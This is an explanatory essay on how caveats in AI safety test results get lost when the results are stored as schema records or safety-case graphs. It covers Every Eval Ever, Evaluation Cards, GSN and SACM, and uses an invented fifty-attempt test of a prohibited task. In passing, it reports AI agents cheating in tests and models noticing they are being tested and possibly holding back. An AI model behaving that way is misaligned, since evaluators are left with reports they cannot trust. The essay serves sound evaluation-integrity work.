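# Machine-readable safety claims and the risk of evidence laundering

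## What a machine-readable safety claim is and how its evidence can be laundered

A machine-readable safety claim is a statement that a system is safe, or passed a safety test, stored in defined fields that software can parse. Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous abilities and for behaviour that their own rules forbid. They have mostly published the results as prose, but they and the people who check their work now also write them as data. A test result may become a database record, and a safety case can be written as a graph of linked statements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific purpose and setting. Programs then read the data and act on it, sometimes with no person in between. The producer of a claim is the person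 or program that writes it, and the consumer is the person or program that reads it and acts on it.

### Claims, caveats and schemas

The evidence for a safety claim is usually a batch of test runs and their transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. A score summarises those runs and can leave out a lot. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, searched the transcripts of its own tests of AI agents and found runs in which the model had cheated, which a score alone would not have shown.

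A caveat is any condition, limit, assumption or doubt that a reader needs in order to know how far a claim holds. Removing a caveat changes the claim. For example, a braking test may support the claim that a car stops within forty metres on a dry road. Without "on a dry road", this becomes a different claim, which the test did not support.

A schema is a formal description of the fields a record can contain and the values they can take. Software rejects a record that lacks a required field, but optional fields can be left out. An enumerated field accepts only values from a fixed list, such as "pass", "fail" and "not tested", while a free-text field accepts anything. The schema's designers decide which facts are required and what kind of field each one gets. In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format for AI test results, the name of the evaluation is required but the time it was run is optional,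 according to the field list in *Evaluation Cards* (2026).

How a consumer can use a field depends on the field's type. One line of code can block a model whose result is "fail", but that code can't interpret a free-text paragraph about the conditions under which the result holds. A language model can read the paragraph but may not give it due weight.

Validation is an automatic check that a record obeys its schema. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, call an item "schema-valid" when it parses under the declared schema and meets that schema's constraints on fields, types, identifiers and references. They state explicitly that this does not establish that the item is true, or sufficient for anyone to rely on. For example, a record with "pass" in its result field can be schema-valid even if nobody ran the test.

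### Why people want structured claims

Machine-readable claims still have advantages over prose, one of which is that they are easier to compare. Two prose reports on two models rarely describe the same settings, so a reader may be unable to tell which model did better. *Every Eval Ever* has fields for who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, what generation settings they used and how they computed the metrics, so that others can compare, audit and reanalyse the results. A related aim is to make evaluations easier to reproduce. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Croissant Tasks, a format that specifies an evaluation problem separately from its solution, as a first step towards this.

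A regulator or a large customer may face hundreds of claims about dozens of models, and the models keep changing. If each claim names the version it concerns, software can flag every claim that a new release has made out of date, which people won't do reliably by rereading reports. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* argues that the field still lacks a reusable structure that would work across model types, stages of a system's life and regulatory regimes. Structure also makes gates possible. A gate is an automatic rule that allows or blocks an action depending on the value of a field. For example, a release system might block a model's release until every safety test reads "pass".

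Safety claims written in prose can also overstate their evidence. A review of 445 AI evaluations found that papers frequently "make greater claims than the evidence warrants", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, which reported the finding before the review was published. A schema with a required field for the number of attempts would at least make authors report a figure that they can omit from prose without saying so. There is therefore a good case for structured claims, and the discussion below is about which structure to use.

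### An invented example

The following case is invented, numbers included. A developer wants to know whether its new model will carry out a task that the developer's own policy prohibits. It gives the model 50 attempts and sees no success. A careful engineer might write the result up like this:

> The model never completed the prohibited task in 50 attempts, but that is too few to rule out occasional success. The model had no internet access and could not run code. The developer tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released. The developer designed, ran and scored the test itself, and no outside party has repeated it. In two of the 50 transcripts, the model seemed to notice it was being tested.

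The developer's results database has a field for the name of the test and an enumerated field for the outcome. The engineer's entry reads:

> prohibited task: pass

Nobody has lied. The engineer had to choose between "pass", "fail" and "not tested", and "pass" was plainly the nearest. This is formatting pressure, the push that a form exerts towards statements that fit its fields and away from qualifications that do not. The entry leaves out five caveats:

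1. The small sample. Fifty failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate of nearly 6 per cent. In the database, a pass on 50 attempts looks exactly like a pass on 50,000.
2. The restricted tools. People who use the released model may well give it internet access and let it run code. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a failure in an agent test may come from an ambiguous task or a broken test set-up and not from any lack of ability. In most testing an engineer would hunt down such a fault, because failure is bad news. In a safety test failure is good news, and there is less reason to look.
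3. The earlier version. Strictly, the result concerns a model that the developer did not release.
4. Testing by the developer itself. This is no sign of dishonesty, but a consumer would give more weight to the same result from someone with nothing to gain from it.
5. The two transcripts. If the model behaves differently when it notices a test, those two runs reveal little about its behaviour in ordinary use. Two is also a minimum, since a model could notice a test without writing anything that gives this away.

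The word "pass" in the entry also implies a pass mark, which the prose doesn't contain. Somebody decided that zero successes in 50 attempts was good enough, and the database records that decision but not the reasons for it.

An automated gate only checks whether the field's value is "pass". A person who knows the word is shorthand may look up the full report, if the entry links to it and they have time to read it.

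### Evidence laundering

As used here, evidence laundering means that a claim comes to look better supported than its evidence allows as it passes through formats and intermediaries that drop its limits or hide its origin. The engineer's example is a small case in which one step was enough. More steps can follow, as when a public website copies the entry and omits the developer's name.

The phrase "evidence laundering" has no settled definition, and its older uses come from American criminal law. *Evidence Laundering in a Post-Herring World* (Levine, Turner and Wright, 2016) applies it to cases where one police officer makes a constitutional mistake in gathering evidence and passes the evidence to a second officer, who develops it further and delivers it to prosecutors, by which time the taint has gone. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2018), an NACDL training session for defence lawyers, it means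 that the government hides how it first obtained evidence by arranging a second way to obtain it. Li and Xia use it for a compromised program that signs a well-formed record of something false. Their use is narrower and describes something worse than what happened to the engineer's result, where the underlying evidence was genuine.

Several authors describe much the same process under other names. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe statements that gain standing merely by crossing a trusted interface. In their example, an AI agent calls a "risk assessor" tool that is itself only a language model, and the agent's software records the tool's guess as an observation. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses "safety attribute laundering" for cases where information about a statement's source disappears and the statement then appears to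 have a stronger role than its origin warrants. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes "replication laundering", in which one AI system cites another's claim as prior evidence and the claim later returns as its own confirmation. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, use "smoothing" for AI-written reports whose conclusions are stronger than their sources. A sales page from the publisher Elsevier, *The claim that traveled too far* (2026), illustrates "provenance laundering" with a finding, from a small sample, that an additive "may preserve" a material's strength. Three handoffs later, the claim is that the additive "preserves" it.

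The process is much older than AI agents. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, complained of an "uncertainty laundering" that begins with data and ends with success as measured by statistical significance. Journals have long treated a p-value below 0.05 as success. The p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as the actual data if there were no real effect. The threshold turns a noisy measurement into a yes or a no, as also happened with the 50 attempts. Chance's *The AAA Tranche of Subprime Science* describes how people then feel safe to act as if a hypothesis were unquestionably true, much as they can when a claim passes a gate.

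Gelman also points out that researchers can reach a meaningless result through a series of reasonable choices without realising it, so laundering does not require bad faith. Gelman doubts that replacing the p-value with a better summary would help much, because people can twist confidence intervals and the other alternatives in the same way. For the same reason, adding an uncertainty field to a schema may not prevent laundering.

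*Corporations’ use and misuse of evidence to influence health policy*, a study of the fight over taxes on sugary drinks, uses "source laundering" to mean citing a secondary source that masks the industry origin of the data. For example, one business group cited a report by the consultancy Oxford Economics on cross-border shopping in Denmark, but the report's comments on the subject came entirely from Danish food and grocery trade bodies. A developer's own test result can similarly seem independent when it is cited through someone else's database.

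### Fabrication and safety-washing

Fabrication means making up evidence. If the developer had run no tests and entered "pass", or had seen three successes and recorded none, the claim would have been false from the start, and an inspector with the transcripts could prove it. Laundering requires no false statement at any point. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* places this kind of communication between honesty and lying. One of its examples is the World Health Organization's statement that breastfeeding improves IQ, which omits serious doubt about whether breastfeeding is the cause.

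Laundering can still be dishonest, as when somebody removes a caveat on purpose. The catalogue *questionable practices ml* sensibly marks whether each bad practice in machine-learning research could happen by accident. Training a model on the test questions plausibly could, unlike obtaining the private answers to a test. Leaving out a caveat could also be accidental, which makes a deliberate case hard to prove.

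Safety-washing, a word modelled on "greenwashing", is about reputation. *Beware safety-washing* defines it as misleading people into thinking that products or practices are safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company. Its examples include a company that features its safety team in the media while giving the team little power. Safety-washing need not involve a test result, whereas laundering always concerns a particular claim and the evidence behind it. Laundering can also happen between two databases inside a single company, without any public audience. The two overlap when a company advertises a "pass" that rests on laundered evidence.

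### Three questions to put to a claim

Motives are hard to establish, so it helps to have a test that doesn't depend on them. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes asking what exactly is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match.

The brief applies these to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65 per cent of the time. It finds that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Developers would need more evidence, from other fields and from open-ended questions, to show that the model can answer graduate-level questions in specialised sciences generally. The same score leaves the claim that the model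 has general graduate-level reasoning largely unsupported. The brief is mainly about claims of ability, but it says the method also fits claims about risk. It notes that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify AI systems by risk.

The entry "prohibited task: pass" could mean that an earlier version of the model, with restricted tools, did not complete the task in 50 attempts. It could also mean that the released model cannot do the task, or even that it is safe to deploy. A gate that releases the model because of this entry has in effect chosen the last meaning. The entry also does not record what was tested, so a consumer who has nothing else cannot check whether the claim matches the test.

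The engineer's paragraph shows that the test supports the narrow claim but not the broader ones. The gap is larger than it is for broad claims about GPQA, because a high GPQA score at least shows that the model can answer those questions, unless the answers leaked. A model that fails 50 times may be unable to do the task, may only have lacked the tools, or may have noticed it was being tested and held back. The results database records a pass in all three cases.

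## Evaluation results as structured records

The results database in the engineer's example had one field for the name of the test and one for its outcome. Real formats have room for far more. The broadest public one is *Every Eval Ever*, which stores each evaluation run as a JSON document, a text file of named fields and their values. By May 2026 its repository held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models. Contributors had scraped many of these results from leaderboards and papers. The engineer could have recorded most of the five caveats in this format, but the record would still have passed validation with nearly all of them left out.

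### The schema block by block

Version 0.2.0 of the schema requires six top-level fields, and version 0.2.2, which the project was reviewing in July 2026, requires seven. Most of the fields that could hold a caveat are optional in both versions.

The source block records where a result came from. The producer has to state whether the result comes from an actual run or from documentation such as a paper, which organisation supplied it, and how the evaluator is related to the model. The permitted values for that relationship are "first_party", "third_party", "collaborative" and "other". Consumers depend on this field to tell whether a developer evaluated its own model, but its definition is still unsettled. EvalEval's *Review summary*, which collects comments on the schema for the coalition that maintains it, showed 79 open comments and none resolved. One open issue is whether a developer's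 own score counts as a third-party result when it is republished by a site such as LLM Stats, which gathers scores from elsewhere. An open proposal would fill in the field according to who produced the score and list LLM Stats only as the aggregator.

Version 0.2.2 adds a required block for the testing software, which can affect a model's score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, Meta's 2023 model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 when the testers used a program called HELM and 48.8 when they used another, lm-eval-harness. The repository keeps both records, and the software field shows why they differ. However, a producer can satisfy the requirement by typing "unknown". EvalEval's reviewers want the documentation to show that fallback explicitly, but they have not decided whether "unknown" suits every kind of value.

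The model block requires a name and an identifier. It has optional fields for the service or software that ran the model, because the same model can behave differently when different providers host it.

All the generation settings are optional. They include the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum length of an answer. Records of agent tests also have fields for the tools the model had, the limits on time and messages, and the sandbox it ran in.

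Each entry in the results block needs the name of the evaluation, the source of its data, a score, and a flag for whether lower scores are better. The flag matters because a score of 0.31 may be good on a measure of toxicity and poor on a coding test. The metric's name alone isn't enough to interpret a score. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, and Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token but 8.79 per word for identical predictions. The schema also has no flag for averages. A reviewer complained that "Mean win rate" has the same structure as the individual benchmarks beneath it, so their software has to guess which is which. An average over ten kinds of hazard could likewise be mistaken for a single test, which would hide a very bad result in one category.

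Finally, an optional companion file can hold one line per test item, with the prompt, the model's output and the score. For agents, it can hold the whole transcript, including every tool call. This file is the only part of the format where readers could see for themselves that a model had detected it was being tested.

### The 50 attempts as a record

A careful engineer might encode the prohibited-task result like this. The calculator is a new detail, added so that the list of tools isn't empty.

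```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "prohibited-task/example_model-preview/1788000000",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1788000000",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example Developer",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "in-house", "version": "unknown" },
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Example Model Preview",
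    "id": "example/model-preview"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "prohibited task",
    "source_data": {
      "dataset_name": "prohibited task",
      "source_type": "other"
    },
    "metric_config": {
      "lower_is_better": true,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.0,
      "uncertainty": {
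        "confidence_interval": {
          "lower": 0.0,
          "upper": 0.058,
          "confidence_level": 0.95
        },
        "num_samples": 50
      }
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {
        "agentic_eval_config": {
          "available_tools": [{ "name": "calculator" }]
        }
      },
      "additional_details": {
        "test_awareness": "seemed to notice the test in 2 of 50 transcripts"
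      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The score here is the success rate, so 0.0 is the best possible result. This is already an improvement on "prohibited task: pass", because a rate does not imply that anybody set a pass mark. The five caveats end up in these places:

| Caveat | Where it goes | Does the schema require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | The sample count and interval, under "uncertainty" | No |
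| Restricted tools | The list of available tools | No |
| Earlier version | The identifier of the tested model | Yes, but no field names the version released |
| Testing by the developer | The evaluator's relationship to the model | Yes, but no field covers whether anyone repeated the test |
| Two transcripts | A free-form entry, or the companion file | No |

Even in this generous version, some of the caveats are hard to recover. The record lists the tools the model had, so a consumer has to notice that a web browser and a code interpreter are missing. The tested model's identifier helps only a consumer who knows the released model's identifier and compares the two. The engineer's remark that no outside party had repeated the test probably shouldn't go in the record, since it would become false as soon as one did. A consumer can search the repository for a second record, but finding none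 could mean that nobody repeated the test or that nobody uploaded the result.

If the engineer deletes the "uncertainty" and "generation_config" objects, the record is still valid. It then amounts to a developer's report that a named model scored 0.0 on a test called "prohibited task".

### How a field loses a caveat

The schema allows at least six ways for this to happen, and most of them would be possible in any format of this kind.

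1. No field exists. The schema has no place reserved for signs that a model noticed the test. The top level of a record is closed, so if the engineer added a field there called "caveats", the validator would reject the whole record. The designers admitted a field only if some existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected other people to be able to supply it. These are reasonable criteria for a shared format, but a caveat that testers have only recently begun to look for will do badly on them.

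2. The schema requires a score but not its uncertainty. Even the sample count sits inside the optional "uncertainty" object. Filling in that object can also mislead. Version 0.2.0 gives a formula for the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples. Fifty identical failures have a standard deviation of zero. A producer who follows the formula faithfully will record a standard error of 0.0, and a consumer could take that for certainty.

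3. An interval needs two bounds but no confidence level. Fifty failures in 50 attempts give an upper bound on the success rate of about 3 per cent at 80 per cent confidence, 6 per cent at 95 and 9 per cent at 99. A developer who records the 3 per cent and omits the level will seem to have better evidence than one who records the 6 per cent, although both have the same result.

4. "Unknown" becomes a number. Some results are levels such as low, medium and high, which the producer converts to 1, 2 and 3. A producer can set a flag showing that the scale also has an unknown level, and version 0.2.0 then uses a score of −1 for it. A program that ignores the flag will treat −1 as a score like any other.

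5. A default fills a silence. *Every Eval Ever* promises to leave unknown settings out instead of silently supplying a default. Version 0.2.0 nevertheless gives a default of 1 for the number of times an agent may submit an answer. A validator won't write that 1 into the record, but software that loads the record may well do so. If the agent really had five tries, its score on a test of ability will look more impressive than it was. On the prohibited task the same mistake would make the developer's evidence look weaker, if anything, but in both cases the consumer is reading a number that nobody entered.

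6. The caveat goes into a free-form slot. Several blocks have an "additional_details" object in which producers can make up their own names for things. One developer might write "test_awareness" and another "eval_aware", and a gate that looks for one will miss the other. In version 0.2.2 the values have to be text, so a program can't compare "2 of 50" with a limit unless somebody writes code to interpret it. The project's own procedure for contested records puts the "disputed" flag in this slot. A program could therefore rely on a disputed score without ever reading the flag.

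### A missing test that improves the average

The −1 does the most damage in arithmetic. Suppose that four tests each give a model a risk rating, with 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. Two tests came out high and one medium, and nobody ran the fourth. A program that averages everything in the score field computes

(3 + 3 + 2 − 1) / 4 = 1.75

and reports a risk somewhat below medium. The three real ratings average 2.67. Had somebody run the fourth test, the average would have been 2.25 if the rating was low and 2.75 if it was high, so no result on the missing test could have produced 1.75. The developer does better by skipping the test than by getting the best possible rating on it.

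Where higher scores are better, the same error makes a model look worse, so its developer has a strong reason to find the mistake and complain. The developer has much less reason to do so on a risk scale, where the error makes the model look safer.

A zero can have a similar effect. The software that converts lm-eval-harness logs into the format gives a test item a score of 0.0 if it finds no numeric score. This is harsh but cautious on an exam, but on the prohibited task, where 0.0 means that the model did not do the forbidden thing, a crash in the scoring program would look like good behaviour. Something similar happened on an ordinary benchmark. When the *Every Eval Ever* team reran published HELM tests, it found that the Pythia model's official outputs on one reasoning test were empty and had scored zero. In the team's own run, the model produced text and its scores were low but above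 zero.

### How much of the record people fill in

*Every Eval Ever* measured how often nine of its fields were filled in, weighting 31 source formats equally. The model's name appeared in 100 per cent of rows and a link to the source in 96 per cent. The number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate appeared in only 30 per cent, and the temperature and maximum output length in 23 per cent each.

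The equal weighting makes the records look more complete than they are. The field for the service that ran the model has a fill rate of 27 per cent on this measure, but it is missing or "unknown" in 98 per cent of all rows, presumably because the largest suppliers rarely give it. One supplier, the research-paper site alphaXiv, accounts for 71 per cent of the runs.

These figures describe what reached the repository. A paper might give its temperature in an appendix that whoever extracted the score never opened. The original testers may therefore have been more careful than the fill rates suggest, though a program that reads only the record still lacks the missing details.

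### The four signals of Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* joins these records to descriptions of the benchmarks and models and displays the result on a public site. It attaches each score to a path, not just a benchmark's name, so "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is identified as accuracy on the advanced part of a set called MATH-500. The site also computes four signals meant to show readers what a score lacks. An audit in June 2026 applied them to 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models.

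The reproducibility signal flags a result if any of certain fields is empty. For ordinary tests, these fields are the temperature and the maximum output length. Tests of agents also require the testing software, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. The audit grouped the reports into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5 per cent of these lacked at least one field. All the agent tests lacked both the plan and the limits.

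That number is startling, but a blank temperature is not always an omission, since some hosted models do not let the tester choose one. The signal also does not cover random seeds, hardware or sample size, so a developer could fill in every field on the list for the prohibited task and still not disclose that there were only 50 attempts.

*A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the front page of EvalEval's live site, gives a lower figure, with 78 per cent of 134,652 results leaving some setup item undisclosed. This does not show that reporting has improved, because the corpus is different. EvalEval also now asks developers to disclose items that include the reasoning budget, the test set and the number of attempts, so the two percentages may not measure the same thing. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) provide better corroboration from outside the project. They audited 55 papers on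 systems built from language models and found that 75 per cent lacked controls on randomness and 61 per cent lacked records of the intermediate steps.

Developers reported less reproducibility information than outsiders did. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the audit had reports from both the developer and someone else. On average, outsiders filled in 16.6 per cent of the basic reproducibility fields and developers 0.0 per cent. Some of this gap may be due to secrecy, but some could come from how the scores were reported. Developers usually announce scores in a table or a blog post, while outside testers are more likely to use standard software whose logs a converter can read. Whatever the cause, the missing fields are a problem for any gate that requires them.

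The completeness signal is a benchmark's average fill rate across 28 fields, including its goals, its limitations and the uses it is unsuitable for. The median across 635 benchmarks is 10.7 per cent, equivalent to filling in three of the 28 fields. I would be wary of taking this as a measure of how badly people document their benchmarks.

Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have an automatically generated description card, which supplies most of these fields. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card score 93 per cent and those without score 11 per cent. The median benchmark has no card, so the median score mainly reflects how many benchmarks the card-writing software has covered.

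*Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when the score shows only that somebody filled in the documentation. For that reason, the site gives no grades and sets no pass marks.

The provenance signal shows who reported a score, whether anyone else did, and which risks the benchmark relates to. Of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2 per cent had a report from only one party. That party is often not the developer, and outsiders supplied 87 per cent of the results for GPT-5. Reports that came only from developers made up 15.1 per cent for agent benchmarks and 0.8 per cent for safety benchmarks. The safety figure is encouraging, but it covers public benchmarks, and a developer's private test of a prohibited task would not be in the corpus unless somebody uploaded it. The signal also relies on the relationship field, and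 the schema's reviewers still disagree about what that field means.

The comparability signal flags a case when the gap between the highest and lowest scores for the same model and metric is more than 5 per cent of the metric's range. It flagged 94 of the 181 cases (51.9 per cent) in which several organisations had reported the same metric. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, for example, ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent across three organisations. So when another organisation checks a score, the results often don't match, although these 181 cases are a small and probably unusual part of the corpus.

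A uniform threshold suits safety tests poorly. Suppose one tester sees no successes on the prohibited task, and an outside tester repeats it and sees two in 50 attempts. The scores, 0.00 and 0.04, are too close to trigger the signal, even though only the second test shows that the model sometimes does the task. Conversely, if a model succeeds half the time, two honest runs of 50 attempts will, more often than not, differ by more than five points purely by chance.

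### What the public records overrepresent

Both corpora are skewed towards certain models and tests. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges that its corpus overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. American models, particularly OpenAI's GPT models, dominate *Every Eval Ever*, and five companies account for 23 of its 24 most often evaluated systems. The format works best for text and single models, and only partly supports tests in which several agents interact.

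For safety claims, the choice of tests is the bigger problem. Most of the 25 most common benchmarks in the repository test reasoning, mathematics, coding or general knowledge, and none is mainly a test of dangerous abilities or forbidden behaviour. The audits therefore show how people use optional fields when they report ordinary scores. These data don't show whether safety testers are more careful, because more depends on their results, or disclose less, because the details are sensitive.

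### The summary view and its main caveat

*Evaluation Cards* has two views of its records. The research view lists missing fields and differences in setup. The summary view, the default, puts the same signals into plain language. For example, an empty prompt field becomes "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The designers had interviewed 12 people who work with evaluations, and all the policy specialists among them said people in policy need clear takeaways because they have little time for technical detail.

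For each benchmark, the summary view also has notes under the fixed headings "What it measures", "Main caveat" and "Intended for". A busy official will probably read one caveat but not five. However, somebody has to choose that caveat, and it is hard to choose one that suits every reader. Somebody deciding whether to release a model with internet access most needs to know about the restricted tools, while somebody comparing two developers might care more about the sample size.

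The slot is also attached to the benchmark rather than to individual results. It could hold a general warning, such as that the prohibited task is easy to recognise as a test, but not the fact that this developer tested an earlier version or that this model twice seemed to notice the test. The plain-language signals cover some facts about individual results, including who reported them, but only where a signal exists. EvalEval's guide for readers sensibly explains that a blank means "not reported" and that the absence of a result is not evidence of safety. Readers of the summary may forget this, especially as contributors can also post a score to the model's own page, where, according to EvalEval, a badge links back to the full record.

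### Logs, reporting standards and factsheets

Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, writes a log while a test is running. *Every Eval Ever* says the log contains the task, the model, the software versions, the generation settings, the summary scores and a trace of each sample. Because the software records the settings, nobody has to remember them or decide whether they are worth mentioning. An Inspect log of the prohibited task would have captured the sample size, the tools and the two suspicious transcripts. But it could not have recorded that the developer later released a different version, and somebody would still have to read the transcripts to find the two suspicious ones.

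STREAM is a standard for how developers describe evaluations in their model reports, and Eval Factsheets is a structured form for documenting an evaluation. Both set out what a person should explain to readers. *Evaluation Cards* classes them as partial reporting frameworks, not as formats for data from individual runs. An engineer who follows either one has space to explain why an earlier version of a model is, or is not, a good guide to the released version.

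## Safety cases as structured arguments

A safety case has a natural place for arguments, which a record of scores lacks. One such argument is an engineer's explanation of why an earlier version of a model is a good guide to the released one. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, such as the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to argue that it has met it.

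Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, apply the idea to the most capable AI models and presume that a system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly otherwise. The prohibited-task test would belong to what they call an inability argument, that a model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. In their example, the developer has to show that the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million. Fifty failed attempts show only that the success rate on one task is probably below 6 per cent. The developer needs further reasoning to get from that result to the required threshold, and several notations let an author write such reasoning down in pieces that a reader can check.

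### Goals, solutions and the nodes around them

Researchers at the University of York began developing Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines six main kinds of node:

| Node | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, written as a full sentence | The model cannot do the prohibited task |
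| Strategy | How lower goals support a higher one | Argue from repeated failure to inability |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Report on 50 attempts |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim | "Cannot" means succeeding less than once in ten attempts |
| Assumption | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The released model is no better at the task than the tested version |
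| Justification | The author's reason for a claim or strategy | Fifty attempts is the company's usual number |

Two kinds of link join the nodes. "SupportedBy" links run from a goal to the lower goals or solutions that support it, sometimes through a strategy. "InContextOf" links attach contexts, assumptions and justifications. Software can check for loops, which are not allowed because a goal cannot support itself, even indirectly.

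An author who uses a support link to connect a goal to a solution is claiming that the evidence is sufficient to establish that the goal is true. Core GSN has no weaker link for evidence that supports a goal without establishing it. An author with doubts can use an extension to attach a separate argument about confidence to the link, but is not required to. SCSC acknowledges that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument.

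Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath the node they are attached to, so an author states them once, at the top, instead of repeating them. If somebody copies one branch into another document, they leave behind every assumption stated higher up, and the branch will still look complete.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which several AI safety cases use, has only three kinds of node. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular object. An argument is the rule that connects the claim to what the author knows or assumes, and evidence is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust. CAE gives the reasoning step its own node, whereas GSN lets an author link a goal directly to a solution. Basic CAE has no separate node for context or assumptions, so the author has to write them into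 the claims and arguments.

### The 50 attempts as a goal structure

A careful engineer might draw the prohibited-task result like this:

```
Goal G1: The released model cannot do the prohibited task
  in context of  Context C1: "Cannot" means succeeding less than
                 once in ten attempts
  in context of  Assumption A1: The released model is no better at
                 the task than the tested version
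  in context of  Assumption A2: Internet access and running code
                 would not help the model
  supported by   Solution Sn1: Developer's report on 50 attempts
      link challenged by  Solution Sn2: Two transcripts in which the
                          model seemed to notice the test
```

This is much better than "prohibited task: pass". In context C1, the engineer has to say what "cannot" means. Fifty failures support a limit of one success in ten attempts, but supporting a limit of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 failures in a row. Assumption A2 is uncomfortable to write because internet access very probably would help, and an honest engineer who sees it on the page may narrow the goal instead.

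The two transcripts use an extension of GSN for recording challenges, which can target any node or link. They cast doubt on the step from the report to the goal, not on the report itself, which is accurate about the 50 attempts. SCSC warns that people too easily challenge valid evidence when they should challenge the inference from it.

Suppose that a tool now exports only the goals and solutions, perhaps to fill a table for a regulator.

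| Caveat | Where the engineer put it | After the export |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | Title of solution Sn1, with the meaning of "cannot" in context C1 | The number 50 survives, but "cannot" has no definition |
| Restricted tools | Assumption A2 | Gone |
| Earlier version | Assumption A1 | Gone |
| Testing by the developer | Title of solution Sn1 | Survives, because the engineer happened to write "Developer's" |
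| Two transcripts | Solution Sn2, as a challenge | Survives, but may look like support |

The last row shows the most serious problem. GSN draws a challenge as an ordinary goal or solution, connected by a different style of arrow. If the export keeps the node but drops the arrow, the table will list two pieces of evidence under the goal, even though one of them is evidence against it.

No published tool is known to behave exactly like this, but the formats allow it. The program gsn2x draws GSN diagrams from text files, and its documentation, *Syntax in YAML*, lists every field as optional, including those for context, challenges and defeat. gsn2x's *Standard support* once listed the whole challenge extension as "not planned", but the syntax now covers it and has separate node types called "CounterGoal" and "CounterSolution". A table that kept the node type would at least label the two transcripts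 correctly.

### Storing the argument as data

GSN is mainly a way of drawing arguments. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes software standards, publishes the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, so that programs can exchange arguments. SACM serves as a schema, listing the kinds of elements and links that a stored argument may contain. The current formal version is 2.3, from October 2023, and a beta of version 2.4 came out in September 2026.

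Every claim in SACM 2.3 has a status, which OMG limits to six values:

| Status | What the author declares |
|---|---|
| asserted | The claim is put forward, and a supporting argument should exist or follow |
| assumed | The claim deliberately has no support |
| needsSupport | The claim requires further evidence or argument |
| axiomatic | The claim is true as an axiom |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated the claim |
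| asCited | The claim rests on another claim that it cites |

Links are assertions too, so they carry the same statuses. An author can therefore accept a test report as accurate and mark the link from the report to the claim as defeated. Each link also has a flag called "isCounter". Setting it to true on an evidence link turns the link into counter-evidence. In simplified notation, part of the engineer's argument becomes:

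```
Claim C1
  statement: "The released model cannot do the prohibited task"
  status:    asserted
Claim C2
  statement: "The released model is no better at the task
              than the tested version"
  status:    assumed
ContextLink L1:   from C2 to C1
EvidenceLink L2:  from "Report on 50 attempts" to C1
EvidenceLink L3:  from "Two transcripts" to L2, isCounter: true
```

A program can now find every assumption in a safety case with one search. But the default status, "asserted", covers both a claim backed by ten years of evidence and one typed a minute ago. There is no status for a claim that is supported, or for one that has been challenged and not yet answered. Adding counter-evidence does not change a claim's status, because somebody has to set "defeated" separately. A gate that accepts every "asserted" claim would therefore accept C1 despite the two transcripts. Proposed edits in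 OMG's issue tracker would add a rule that a conclusion counts as undefeated only if its premises do.

The "isCounter" flag defaults to false, so a converter that omits it will turn the two transcripts into support for the link they were meant to undermine, just as the careless export did.

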